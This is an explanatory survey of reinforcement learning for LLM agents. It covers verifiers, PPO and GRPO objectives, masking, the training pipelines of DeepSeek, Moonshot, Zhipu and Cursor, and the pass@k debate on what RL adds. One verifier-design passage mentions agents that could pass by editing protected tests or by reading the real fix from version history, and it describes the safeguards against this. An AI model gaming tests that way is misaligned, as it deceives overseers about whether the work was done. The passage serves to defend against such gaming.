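# Reinforcement learning recipes for LLM agents: what is settled and what is contested

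## How a language-model agent is trained with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Laboratories use it to turn language models, which are first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), into agents. An agent is a model that acts in an environment over many turns and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. For example, a coding agent edits files and runs programs, and a search agent sends queries and reads the results.

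*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, formalizes the difference between training an agent and earlier RL on language models. In the earlier work, an episode was mostly one prompt and one response, so it lasted a single step and the model saw everything relevant from the start. An agent takes many steps in an environment that changes as it acts, and it sees only part of that environment. For a coding agent, the unseen part includes every file it has not yet opened.

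### One bug, from report to reward

Suppose a user reports that a date library rejects 29 February in leap years. The agent receives the report, a list of tools, and a copy of the repository inside a container, an isolated environment where it can run commands without affecting anything outside it. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an openly released training pipeline for software agents, provides three tools: one runs shell commands, one views and edits files, and one submits the finished work.

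The model writes its reasoning and then a tool call, perhaps a search for the parsing function. The surrounding software executes the call and appends the output to the transcript, and the model continues. It opens the file, changes a condition, runs a test, reads an error message and edits again. The loop ends when the agent submits or reaches a step limit. The complete attempt, including the model's actions and the environment's responses, is called a rollout, or trajectory. When Song and colleagues ran two strong models on such tasks, most successful rollouts took between 20 and 60 turns.

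A verifier then computes the reward. It extracts the agent's changes as a patch and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests reproduce the bug, and the pass-to-pass tests check that behaviour that worked before still works. The reward is 1 if every test in both sets passes and 0 otherwise, so a patch that fixes the leap-year bug but breaks one unrelated function gets a reward of 0, the same as an empty patch. A reward based only on the final result is called an outcome reward.

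Small choices in the verifier determine what can earn a reward of 1. The coding pipeline in *Li²SAO* (2026) scores each patch in a fresh container. It resets the repository to the original commit, applies the patch, restores the protected test files and then runs the tests, so an agent can't pass by editing them. It also discards rollouts that failed because the container never started or the model server was unreachable, since scoring them as 0 would penalise the model for infrastructure failures. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) has a simpler design, in which the agent's only tool is a shell and hidden tests run in the same container the agent has been working in. Song and colleagues disable the commands that display a project's version history, because the history can contain the real fix.

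Other kinds of agent differ mainly in the verifier. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains search agents with a reward of 1 when the final answer exactly matches the reference answer. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains customer-service agents with a reward of 1 when the conversation leaves the database in the correct state and the user has received the required information.

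### The stages of training

Reinforcement learning comes last in the usual order, after pretraining, continued training on code and agent data, and supervised fine-tuning.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This teaches it language, programming and general knowledge, but gives it almost no experience of acting. The training sequences are also too short to hold a whole repository or a long rollout. They are typically 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, according to the NVIDIA report *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026).

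Continued training, or midtraining, fills the gap. NVIDIA's version uses hundreds of billions of tokens, in sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. Most of the data is natural material from software engineering: packed repositories, proposed code changes with their discussions, commit histories and build logs. Agent rollouts make up 10% to 15%. In an early experiment on a 30-billion-parameter model, Singhal and colleagues gave versions with and without midtraining the same fine-tuning, then tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. The midtrained version solved 63.5% and the other 59.7%. A version midtrained without agent rollouts solved 60.5%, so most of the gain on this benchmark came from the rollouts.

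Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example outputs, which for agents means example rollouts. Song and colleagues generated theirs with two stronger models and discarded the failures. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company Arcee recorded edits, tool calls and test outcomes from multi-step coding sessions so that its model would learn the cycle of editing, running and testing code, then added a short RL stage. SFT done to prepare for RL is called a cold start. The standard reason for it, given by Guo and Zhang in *Reinforcement Learning in LLM and Agentic Training* (2026), is that an unprepared model often produces nothing useful in its first rollouts, so rewards stay near zero and the policy has nothing to learn from.

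In the SWE-Master pipeline, for example, most of the improvement came from SFT. The starting model, with 32 billion parameters, solved under 10% of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 57.8% after SFT and 61.4% after RL. These figures can't be used to rank the two methods, because SFT was applied first, when easier gains were available.

### The policy gradient and PPO

A test suite returns a bare 0 or 1, and no formula connects that number to the model's weights, so the training software cannot differentiate the reward directly. The policy gradient is the way round this. The model, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, is the policy. Let the policy produce a rollout and score it. If the rollout went better than expected, change the weights so that the tokens in it become more probable, and if it went worse, make them less probable. The measure of "better than expected"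 is the advantage, $A$. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the estimated gradient as an average over the sampled data. For a batch of $N$ tokens it comes to

$$g=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage of token $y_t$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token after the text before it, $y_{<t}$. Supervised fine-tuning fits the same template with the advantage fixed at 1 for every token, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, points out. Two things change in RL: the text comes from the model itself, and the weight on a token can be negative.

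Rollouts are expensive, so it is tempting to take several update steps from one batch. After the first step, however, the batch comes from a slightly older policy, and further steps on the plain objective can wreck the model. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method Schulman and colleagues introduced at OpenAI, controls this with the importance ratio $\rho_t$: the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. PPO maximises

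$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ commonly set to 0.2. Say the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the token belongs to a successful rollout. Updates can raise that probability to 0.36, where the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that point the clipped term is the smaller one, it no longer depends on the weights, and the token stops contributing a gradient. For a token in a failed rollout the push downwards stops at 0.24. The minimum makes the rule one-sided: if the probability of a bad token has somehow gone up to 0.40, clipping does not apply and the full correction remains.

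Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, it was −0.39; a very low score on one task made the average negative. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each, so the results suggest but do not prove that clipping helps when training language models.

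PPO computes advantages using a value model (or critic), a second network that predicts the expected reward from each point in a rollout. Suppose the value model predicts 0.3 while the agent is still searching for the right file, and the rollout eventually succeeds and earns a reward of 1. The tokens written at that point get an advantage of about +0.7. Once the agent has found the faulty line, the prediction might be 0.8, and the tokens after that get only about +0.2. PPO can therefore give more credit to the useful parts of a rollout than to the routine ones, provided the value model's predictions are accurate. But the value model is typically about as large as the policy, must be trained alongside it, and has to learn a prediction for each token from a single score at the end. DeepSeek dropped it for these reasons.

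### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, has no value model. It runs the same task several times and scores each rollout against the others. Jin and colleagues adapted the objective for agents by adding a mask, $m_{i,t}$, which equals 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens the environment wrote. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the training software maximises

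$$\mathcal J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\sum_t m_{i,t}}\sum_t m_{i,t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,d_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

with

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t})}$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of rollout $i$, and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything before it, including the prompt. The part with the minimum is PPO's clipped term, but the advantage is now one number for the whole rollout.

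The last term, $\beta\,d_{i,t}$, is the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood when RL began. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the drift at each token as

$$d_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t})}-1$$

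which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The penalty is optional. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.04 and Jin and colleagues to 0.001, while Wolfe, in *GRPO++*, a guide to the method's variants, notes that people training reasoning models frequently leave the term out. Laboratories differ here too: by Guo and Zhang's account GLM-5 trained without a KL penalty, while Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each kept a version of it. Researchers have since changed nearly every other piece of the formula as well, including the division by length and by the standard deviation.

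If the agent attempts the leap-year task eight times and two rollouts succeed, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one rollout had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a success has more influence on the training update when successes are rarer.

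Every token the model wrote in a successful rollout receives the same advantage of +1.73, including those in the wrong turn at step five and the pointless directory listing at step nine. GRPO relies on averaging over many groups to correct for this. Useless actions appear about as often in failures as in successes, so their updates roughly cancel, while the actions that matter appear more often in successes. This averaging requires many samples, which is why, as Lambert observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO usually runs with many more rollouts per prompt than PPO. DeepSeek used 64, Jin and colleagues used 5, and the open model Olmo 3, by Wolfe's account, was trained with 8.

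In the original experiment, DeepSeek made a single update after each round of sampling. The current and old policies were therefore identical at the moment of the update, so every ratio equalled 1 and clipping had no effect. Clipping starts to matter when a batch is reused for several updates or when the rollouts come from an older copy of the model, which is common with agents because their rollouts take so long.

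### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Such a group takes as much compute as any other but contributes no gradient, except any from the KL penalty, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes.

If a model solves a task with probability $p$ and rollouts are independent, the chance of a silent group, in which all $G$ rollouts succeed or all fail, is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. At $G=8$, this is under 1% for $p=0.5$ but about 66% for $p=0.05$, so about two thirds of the compute used on the harder task produces no learning signal. Doubling the group size to 16 lowers the chance to 44%, and DeepSeek's group size of 64 would lower it to about 4%. The chances are the same for an easy task with $p=0.95$.

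The average success rate across a set of tasks can hide the problem. If a model always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, its average is 50%, which looks ideal, but every group of attempts has identical outcomes and so gives no learning signal. Real task sets tend to follow this pattern. Song and colleagues made 3 to 12 attempts at each of their software issues and found that their models either always solved or always failed most of the issues.

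Trainers respond by filtering rollouts or by changing how many they sample for each task. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, the training code waits to update until it has a full batch of rollouts with nonzero advantages. Zhang, Ren and colleagues instead vary the group size, using 16 rollouts for tasks that had failed every recent trial, 8 for tasks with mixed results and 5 for tasks that had always succeeded. Of 112 tasks that the model had failed four times out of four, 70 produced at least one success and one failure in the first pass with larger groups, so many tasks that look impossible after four attempts are only hard. No group size helps when $p$ is truly zero, which is the argument for a cold start.

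### Masking what the environment wrote

A rollout is one long sequence that mixes tokens the model wrote with text the surrounding software inserted, such as file contents, test logs and search results. As *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes, training code feeds the whole finished sequence through the model in one pass and reads off the log-probability of each token the model wrote, skipping the positions that hold the environment's text. The skipped text remains as context for later tokens. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), for example, the database agent can use retrieved rows in later turns, but the importance ratio and the loss exclude those rows.

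Suppose a failed rollout has an advantage of −0.58 and its test run printed an accurate error message. Without a mask, the update would make the model assign a lower probability to that message. In a successful rollout, it would reward the model for text it did not choose. *Selective Rollout* reports sudden spikes in the gradient when the environment emits unexpected text and no mask is in place. Masking mistakes are easy to make in code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL on language models, advises building the mask piece by piece as the rollout grows and having the program halt if the mask and the token sequence differ in length.

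Two groups have measured the effect of the mask on search agents, and both found that it raised average accuracy, by between 1.6 and 8.8 percentage points. Jin and colleagues trained with and without the mask and averaged accuracy over seven question-answering datasets. The mask raised the average from 34.3% to 43.1% with a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 26.2% to 30.3% with a 3-billion-parameter model. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains against a simulated search engine, reports the same comparison for a different 3-billion-parameter model, where the mask raised the average only from 34.5% to 36.1%.

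Supervised fine-tuning also masks the environment's text by convention, but unmasking has a different effect there. The loss on a token always pushes its probability up, so training on the environment's text teaches the model to predict what its commands will do, which is at least a coherent thing to learn. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with and without masking, then applied identical GRPO. After fine-tuning alone, the masked and unmasked versions scored about the same on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. After GRPO, the unmasked 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.2% of tasks on a single attempt, against 5.6% for the masked one. The unmasked 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than its masked counterpart on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but better when any of 16 attempts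 could count (27.0% against 23.6%). The study's error bars cover repeated attempts by the same trained model but not variation between training runs, so gaps of this size call for some caution.

By contrast, Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA found that training on tool responses during midtraining hurt results after SFT. This may be compatible with the findings of Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, who also saw no clear benefit after SFT and found one only after RL. *ECHO* (2026) trains on the environment's text during RL itself. It keeps the policy gradient on the model's own tokens and adds a separate loss for predicting the environment's tokens. None of these results weakens the case for keeping the environment's text out of the policy gradient.

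### Three tests for calling an ingredient settled

Masking is a convenient example for introducing three tests of whether part of a training recipe is settled. The tests measure different things.

- **Adoption.** Most laboratories that publish their methods do it.
- **Ablation.** Somebody changed that one ingredient, kept everything else fixed, and measured a benefit.
- **Replication.** People outside the original group tried it again and got a similar result.

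Adoption of a technique is the easiest evidence to observe, but the weakest evidence that the technique causes better results. A large training run costs too much to repeat with each part removed in turn, so laboratories copy what worked for others, and a practice can spread before anyone has tested it. For example, Singhal and colleagues list Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 among the coding models that include midtraining, but note that technical reports rarely measure the effect of the individual design choices. Masking observations in SFT is another long-standing convention that had hardly been tested. Adoption is also visible only where laboratories publish, and as Song and colleagues complain, the makers of many of the strongest systems disclose little.

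An ablation shows what caused a result, but only for one model, one dataset and one codebase. The finding can change with scale, as it did for single attempts in the unmasking experiment when the model grew from 4 to 8 billion parameters. An effect can also keep its direction but lose most of its size, as the benefit of masking did between *Search-R1* and *ZeroSearch*. A good ablation doesn't guarantee adoption either, since a laboratory with a working pipeline has little reason to change it for a point or two on someone else's benchmark.

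A widely used method can still be hard to replicate. GRPO spread quickly after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, but Wolfe recounts that many open projects at first struggled to reproduce R1's reported results, which suggests that the published description left out important details. Even a successful replication does not show which parts of a recipe are useful. A team that runs the complete recipe and gets the reported score has confirmed that the recipe works as a whole, but some of its parts may contribute nothing.

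## The view that laboratories have converged on one pipeline

By 2026 several laboratories had described their agent training in enough detail for outsiders to compare it stage by stage. Their pipelines overlap a great deal. The laboratories start from a very large pretrained model, fine-tune it on good examples, and then run RL on tasks whose results a program can usually check. Several of the newer pipelines also train a set of specialist models and combine them into one at the end. An optimistic reading is that the basic recipe is now known and only engineering work remains.

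### Specialists that teach one model

The clearest example is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on two models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists for domains such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each specialist goes through SFT on data from its domain and then GRPO, with settings close to those of DeepSeek's earlier models. Rules or test suites supply the reward where a program can check the answer. For other tasks, DeepSeek writes rubrics and uses a generative reward model, a language model that reads and grades rollouts. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and RL trains its grading along with its other abilities.

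DeepSeek also trains separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning by changing the length penalty and context window during RL. Its cluster can interrupt any job at any time, so the software saves each rollout token by token and resumes it later. Restarting interrupted rollouts from scratch would train the model to write shorter ones, because short rollouts are more likely to finish before an interruption.

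The last stage is on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates its own rollouts and learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on them. More than ten specialist models teach a single student. This stage entirely replaces the mixed RL stage that DeepSeek used in its previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, moved in the same direction within half a year. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed by RL, with several rollouts per problem, each scored against the group's mean. Fixed rules score tasks that have verifiable solutions. Generative reward models grade qualities that a test can't measure, such as the appearance of a generated artifact or how strictly an answer follows instructions. The pipeline already used in-house expert models, but only to generate candidate responses for SFT.

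Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and trained it using expert models as teachers. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions RL across general, agentic and coding domains and several levels of reasoning effort. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an engineer's walkthrough of the 47-page report, explains how these fit together. After SFT, Moonshot trains nine complete models, one for each pairing of three domains with three effort levels. Each problem has a token budget, and rollouts that exceed it get a reward of −1. Moonshot starts with the largest budget and gradually lowers it to produce the models that think less. A single student then learns from all nine models, and the teacher for the relevant domain and effort level grades each of the student's rollouts.

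Smaller releases follow the same pattern. Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes five specialists, for software engineering, web coding, terminal work, web search and general tasks. Each gets its own SFT and RL before distillation combines them. In *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a student that has finished SFT learns from four frozen experts. According to a comparison by the vendor VESSL AI, distillation is also the last stage at Xiaomi.

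### Stages in sequence, and a pipeline with no merger

According to *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained a single 744-billion-parameter model in stages. They extended its context from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens during midtraining, then applied SFT, followed by three rounds of RL.

The first round trains reasoning on mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools, using groups of 32 rollouts and rewards of 0 or 1. The second trains agents on more than 10,000 software environments in nine programming languages, plus terminal and search tasks. The third covers general conversation, scored by rules and reward models. Zhipu adds answers by human experts to this round because models optimised only on model-written text drift towards a verbose, formulaic style.

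Zhipu's GLM-5 also ends with on-policy distillation, because training on one objective after another weakens earlier skills. Its teachers are the final checkpoints of its own earlier stages. DeepSeek uses distillation to combine skills that it trained separately, while Zhipu uses it to restore skills that later training damaged.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code editor company Cursor, describes a pipeline with no merging step, because Cursor wanted only a coding agent and had nothing to merge. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, continued pretraining it mostly on code, added a short SFT phase and then ran RL. When a task outgrows the context window, the model summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries, so training favours summaries that keep the useful information.

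Cursor rewards correct, succinct code that follows good engineering practice. It also adds rewards for behaviour, some of them in response to problems that appeared during training, when the model began leaving long trains of thought in code comments or using only the terminal. Finally, it penalises effort with the function

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $x$ combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the curve. For illustration, take $k=1$ and $q=2$, which reduces the formula to $x/(1+x)$. Going from 1 unit of effort to 2 raises the penalty by 0.17, while going from 9 to 10 raises it by only 0.009. The model therefore has a strong reason to be quick on an easy request and little reason to give up early on a hard one.

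### The pipelines side by side

The Kimi K3 row is based on secondary accounts of Moonshot's report. A dash marks a point not covered in those accounts or in the post-training section of the K2.5 report.

| Model | Preparation before RL | Source of reward | Algorithm | KL penalty | Rollouts | Final merging step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | SFT for each specialist | Rules and tests; rubric grading for the rest | GRPO | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Distillation from more than ten specialists |
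| Kimi K2.5 | SFT | Outcome rules; generative reward models | Policy gradient with group-mean baseline | Squared log-ratio penalty towards the policy that generated the rollouts | – | None described |
| Kimi K3 | SFT | Task outcomes, with token budgets | – | Some per-token regularization | Unfinished rollouts resume in the next iteration | Distillation from nine specialists |
| *GLM-5* | Midtraining, SFT | Binary outcomes; rules and reward models in the general stage | GRPO variant for reasoning; group-mean baseline for agents | Removed in reasoning RL | Synchronous for reasoning, asynchronous for agents | Distillation from its own earlier checkpoints |
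| Composer 2 | Continued pretraining, short SFT | Code correctness, brevity and quality; behaviour rewards | Policy gradient with fixed-size groups | Yes | Asynchronous | None |

The recipes are nearly identical on the left side of the table. Every model gets supervised training before RL, and every laboratory uses checkable outcomes wherever it can get them. Four of the five recipes compare several rollouts of the same task, and it is unclear from the accounts of Kimi K3 whether the fifth does too. The starting models are all very large. The smallest in the table is DeepSeek's 284-billion-parameter version, and K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, although each of these models uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one token.

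The laboratories also agree on some details. Kimi K2.5, GLM-5's agent stage and Composer 2 all subtract the group's mean reward but, unlike the original GRPO, don't divide by the standard deviation. Moonshot and Zhipu also replaced PPO's one-sided clipping with nearly the same rule, which discards any token whose importance ratio leaves a fixed range, whatever the sign of its advantage.

Four of the five pipelines also include some pressure towards shorter rollouts. Moonshot had found that models trained under rigid token budgets could not make use of extra tokens later, so for K2.5 it alternated between two phases. In one, the model could use the full token limit. In the other, rollouts had to stay within a budget, but only on problems where the model's average accuracy was already above a threshold. When Moonshot tried this on the earlier K2 Thinking model, output length fell by 25% to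 30% with a negligible effect on scores.

The columns on the right are much less uniform. Cursor keeps a KL penalty, Zhipu removed it from reasoning RL, and Moonshot penalises distance from the policy that generated the rollouts rather than from a fixed reference model. Rollouts may be synchronous, asynchronous or partly carried over. It is therefore fairly safe to say that laboratories have converged on the order of the stages, but much less safe to say so of the optimisation within them.

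### Training in the harness used at deployment

An agent acts through a harness: the tools, prompts and control code around the model. Cursor trains Composer 2 in the same harness that its users run, with equivalent tools and environments that imitate real sessions. It does this because some of what a model learns about using a tool, such as one for editing files, no longer applies if the product uses a different format for that tool.

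Two other laboratories have documented problems that can arise when a harness does not preserve a model's earlier reasoning. Kimi (2026) trained K3 with all earlier reasoning kept in the transcript. It warns in the release notes that output quality "may become highly unstable" if a harness fails to pass this reasoning back, or if a user switches to K3 in the middle of another model's session. DeepSeek-V4 also keeps its full reasoning history while using tools, but it may not do so in harnesses such as Terminus, which present tool results as user messages. DeepSeek recommends using the model without thinking in those harnesses.

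Cursor can match one harness exactly because it controls the product. Laboratories that release weights cannot know which harness their users will choose, so they usually train on a variety of harnesses. Moonshot builds the tools, prompts and memory systems in its training environments from interchangeable parts, varies the configuration between groups of tasks, and can imitate Kimi Code, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw or Hermes. *IQuest-Q1* has an expert dedicated to working across Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, and Kuaishou lists generalisation across harnesses among the things its RL training scales.

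K3 doesn't seem to be tied to Moonshot's own harness, judging by one pair of scores. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, it scored 67.5 in Kimi Code and 67.3 in the much plainer mini-SWE-agent. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that variety in training was the cause. To test that, Moonshot would need to train a second K3 in only one harness. Matching training to use is plausible and known failures support it, but none of these laboratories has published a controlled comparison of training that matches use exactly, training that is varied, and training that is neither.

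### How much the agreement proves

The four laboratories' pipelines are far from independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence. Moonshot accounts for two of the five rows, and Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Detailed reports also make it easy to borrow from other laboratories. GLM-5 takes both GRPO and its sparse attention mechanism from DeepSeek. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on the rivalry between Moonshot and DeepSeek, traces several parts of K3's architecture to DeepSeek as well, including its compressed attention and the way it divides work between shared and specialised subnetworks.

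Laboratories do sometimes check whether a technique helps before adopting or keeping it. Cursor tried excluding rollouts that exceeded the maximum length, a published technique with mixed results elsewhere, and left it out after seeing no benefit at small scale. DeepSeek dropped a stage from its own previous pipeline, and probably had some internal evidence for doing so, since that pipeline already worked. A change to a laboratory's earlier recipe therefore probably deserves more weight than a feature it inherited. Outsiders still can't tell how large the benefit was, or whether the new stage was better or just cheaper.

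There is little published experimental evidence at this scale. In its best experiment on preparation before RL, Cursor gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by SFT on the same small dataset and identical RL. Lower loss after SFT predicted higher reward after a fixed number of RL steps. This is a proper ablation, but it has only three settings and uses a model about one thirtieth the size of the one Cursor shipped. Moonshot calls its token clipping "essential for maintaining training stability" in long tool-using tasks, but gives no figures with that claim.

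The merging step has the weakest support relative to its popularity. DeepSeek argues that distillation avoids the performance loss that mixing domains in a single RL stage often causes, but does not compare scores for the two methods. Zhipu mixed four domains in its reasoning stage and reported stable, significant gains in all of them. These findings may be compatible, because Zhipu's four domains are fairly similar, while DeepSeek had to combine agents, mathematics and ordinary instruction following. Alternatively, mixed RL may work well when done carefully, and the main advantage of specialists may be that separate teams can train them at the same time. A laboratory could test this by giving both methods the same starting model, tasks and compute.

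A team could follow every column of the GLM-5 row and still fail, because the table omits some important choices. For example, Zhipu found that the operation selecting which earlier tokens GLM-5 attends to had to give identical results each time it ran. With faster, non-deterministic versions, performance collapsed after a few RL steps.

The complete pipelines are even harder for outsiders to replicate. *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation* (Tim Rots, 2026) rebuilds K3's architecture from the report and matches its parameter count to within 0.1%. The repository includes functions for SFT, the nine specialists and distillation, but no program that runs SFT or RL, and it reproduces no benchmark score. Moonshot's training data and internal evaluations are private, and almost no one else could train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Moonshot has released the software that manages K3's sandboxes,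 but not the RL code that used them. Meituan has disclosed less about LongCat-2.0, for which VESSL AI lists the distillation loss, the teacher set-up and the reward as undisclosed.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no row in the table. Outsiders can see mostly the interface of their agents. *CoT-Proxy* (2026), a study of distillation from closed models, notes that providers of such models return at most a summary of the reasoning and encrypt the rest to prevent others from training on it. Anthropic's public documentation explains how Claude can reason between tool calls and keep that reasoning across turns. Zhipu cites it as the first description of reasoning between calls, and GLM-5 has both features. These disclosures describe how a finished model runs but don't identify its rewards, its RL algorithm or the order of its training stages.

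Closed models also influence open pipelines through the choice of training problems. When Zhipu chose mathematics and science problems for GLM-5's RL training, it kept those that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. The selection therefore depended partly on models whose own training nobody outside OpenAI and Google could copy.

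The missing rows include the best systems. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was about three to six months behind the leading closed models, and Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The leaders might run the same pipeline with more compute and better data, or they might train their agents differently. The agreement among published pipelines is compatible with both possibilities, so although it is good evidence that the laboratories that publish have adopted the same pipeline, it is very little evidence that this pipeline is the best way to train an agent.

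## The view that reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing abilities

All the published pipelines include RL, but researchers disagree about what it adds. The sceptical view is that the model gains its abilities in pretraining, and that RL mostly raises the odds of correct solutions it could already produce.

The way RL works gives this view some initial plausibility. A group of rollouts that all fail contributes no gradient, so the model's first success on any task has to come from its current abilities. The usual answer is that training on easier tasks can change the model enough for it to solve a harder one, even if the original model would hardly ever have solved it.

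The dispute affects where laboratories should put their effort. If the sceptics are right, the starting model limits what RL can achieve, and only better pretraining or a stronger teacher model can raise that limit. Otherwise, longer RL on harder tasks can keep adding abilities.

### What pass@k measures

Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability $p$, its pass@k on that task is $1-(1-p)^k$.

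Suppose one model has a 2% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while another always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. On a single attempt, they score 2% and 60%. The first model overtakes the second at 46 attempts per task, and at 64 it reaches $1-0.98^{64}$, or about 73%, while the second stays at 60%. If RL turned the first model into the second, its single-attempt benchmark score would rise thirtyfold, but it would lose the ability to solve two fifths of the tasks it could once solve with enough attempts.

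In practice, researchers draw $n$ rollouts per task, with $n$ at least as large as k, and count the successes, $c$. They then estimate pass@k as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that a random choice of k of those rollouts includes a success.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on single-turn problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models (the versions without RL) overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds.

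The table shows one of their runs, which used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. The held-out set contains 821 similar problems.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training set | Pass@256, training set | Pass@1, held-out set | Pass@256, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
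| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 on the training problems more than quadrupled, while pass@256 fell slightly. In a related comparison on the 30 AIME 2024 competition problems, a Qwen2.5 base model solved 23 at least once. An RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was guessing the answers to mathematics problems when given hundreds of attempts. They read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The model had solved 25 of these problems and produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, since a program has to pass every test.

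The loss of coverage in the table is fairly small, and repeated training on the same problems may have caused part of it. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps are about 29 passes through the training set. By the end, pass@1 had risen by 33 points on the training problems but only 18 on the held-out ones, which looks like overfitting. Yue and colleagues also limited their conclusion to current methods. They named the lack of multi-turn interaction as one possible cause of the ceiling, so their results leave open whether agents have the same ceiling.

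### Gains from random and wrong rewards

A second result seemed to support the sceptics even more strongly. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the correct reward with progressively worse substitutes. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards added 29.1 percentage points, rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label added 24.1, and rewarding answers by coin toss added 21.4.

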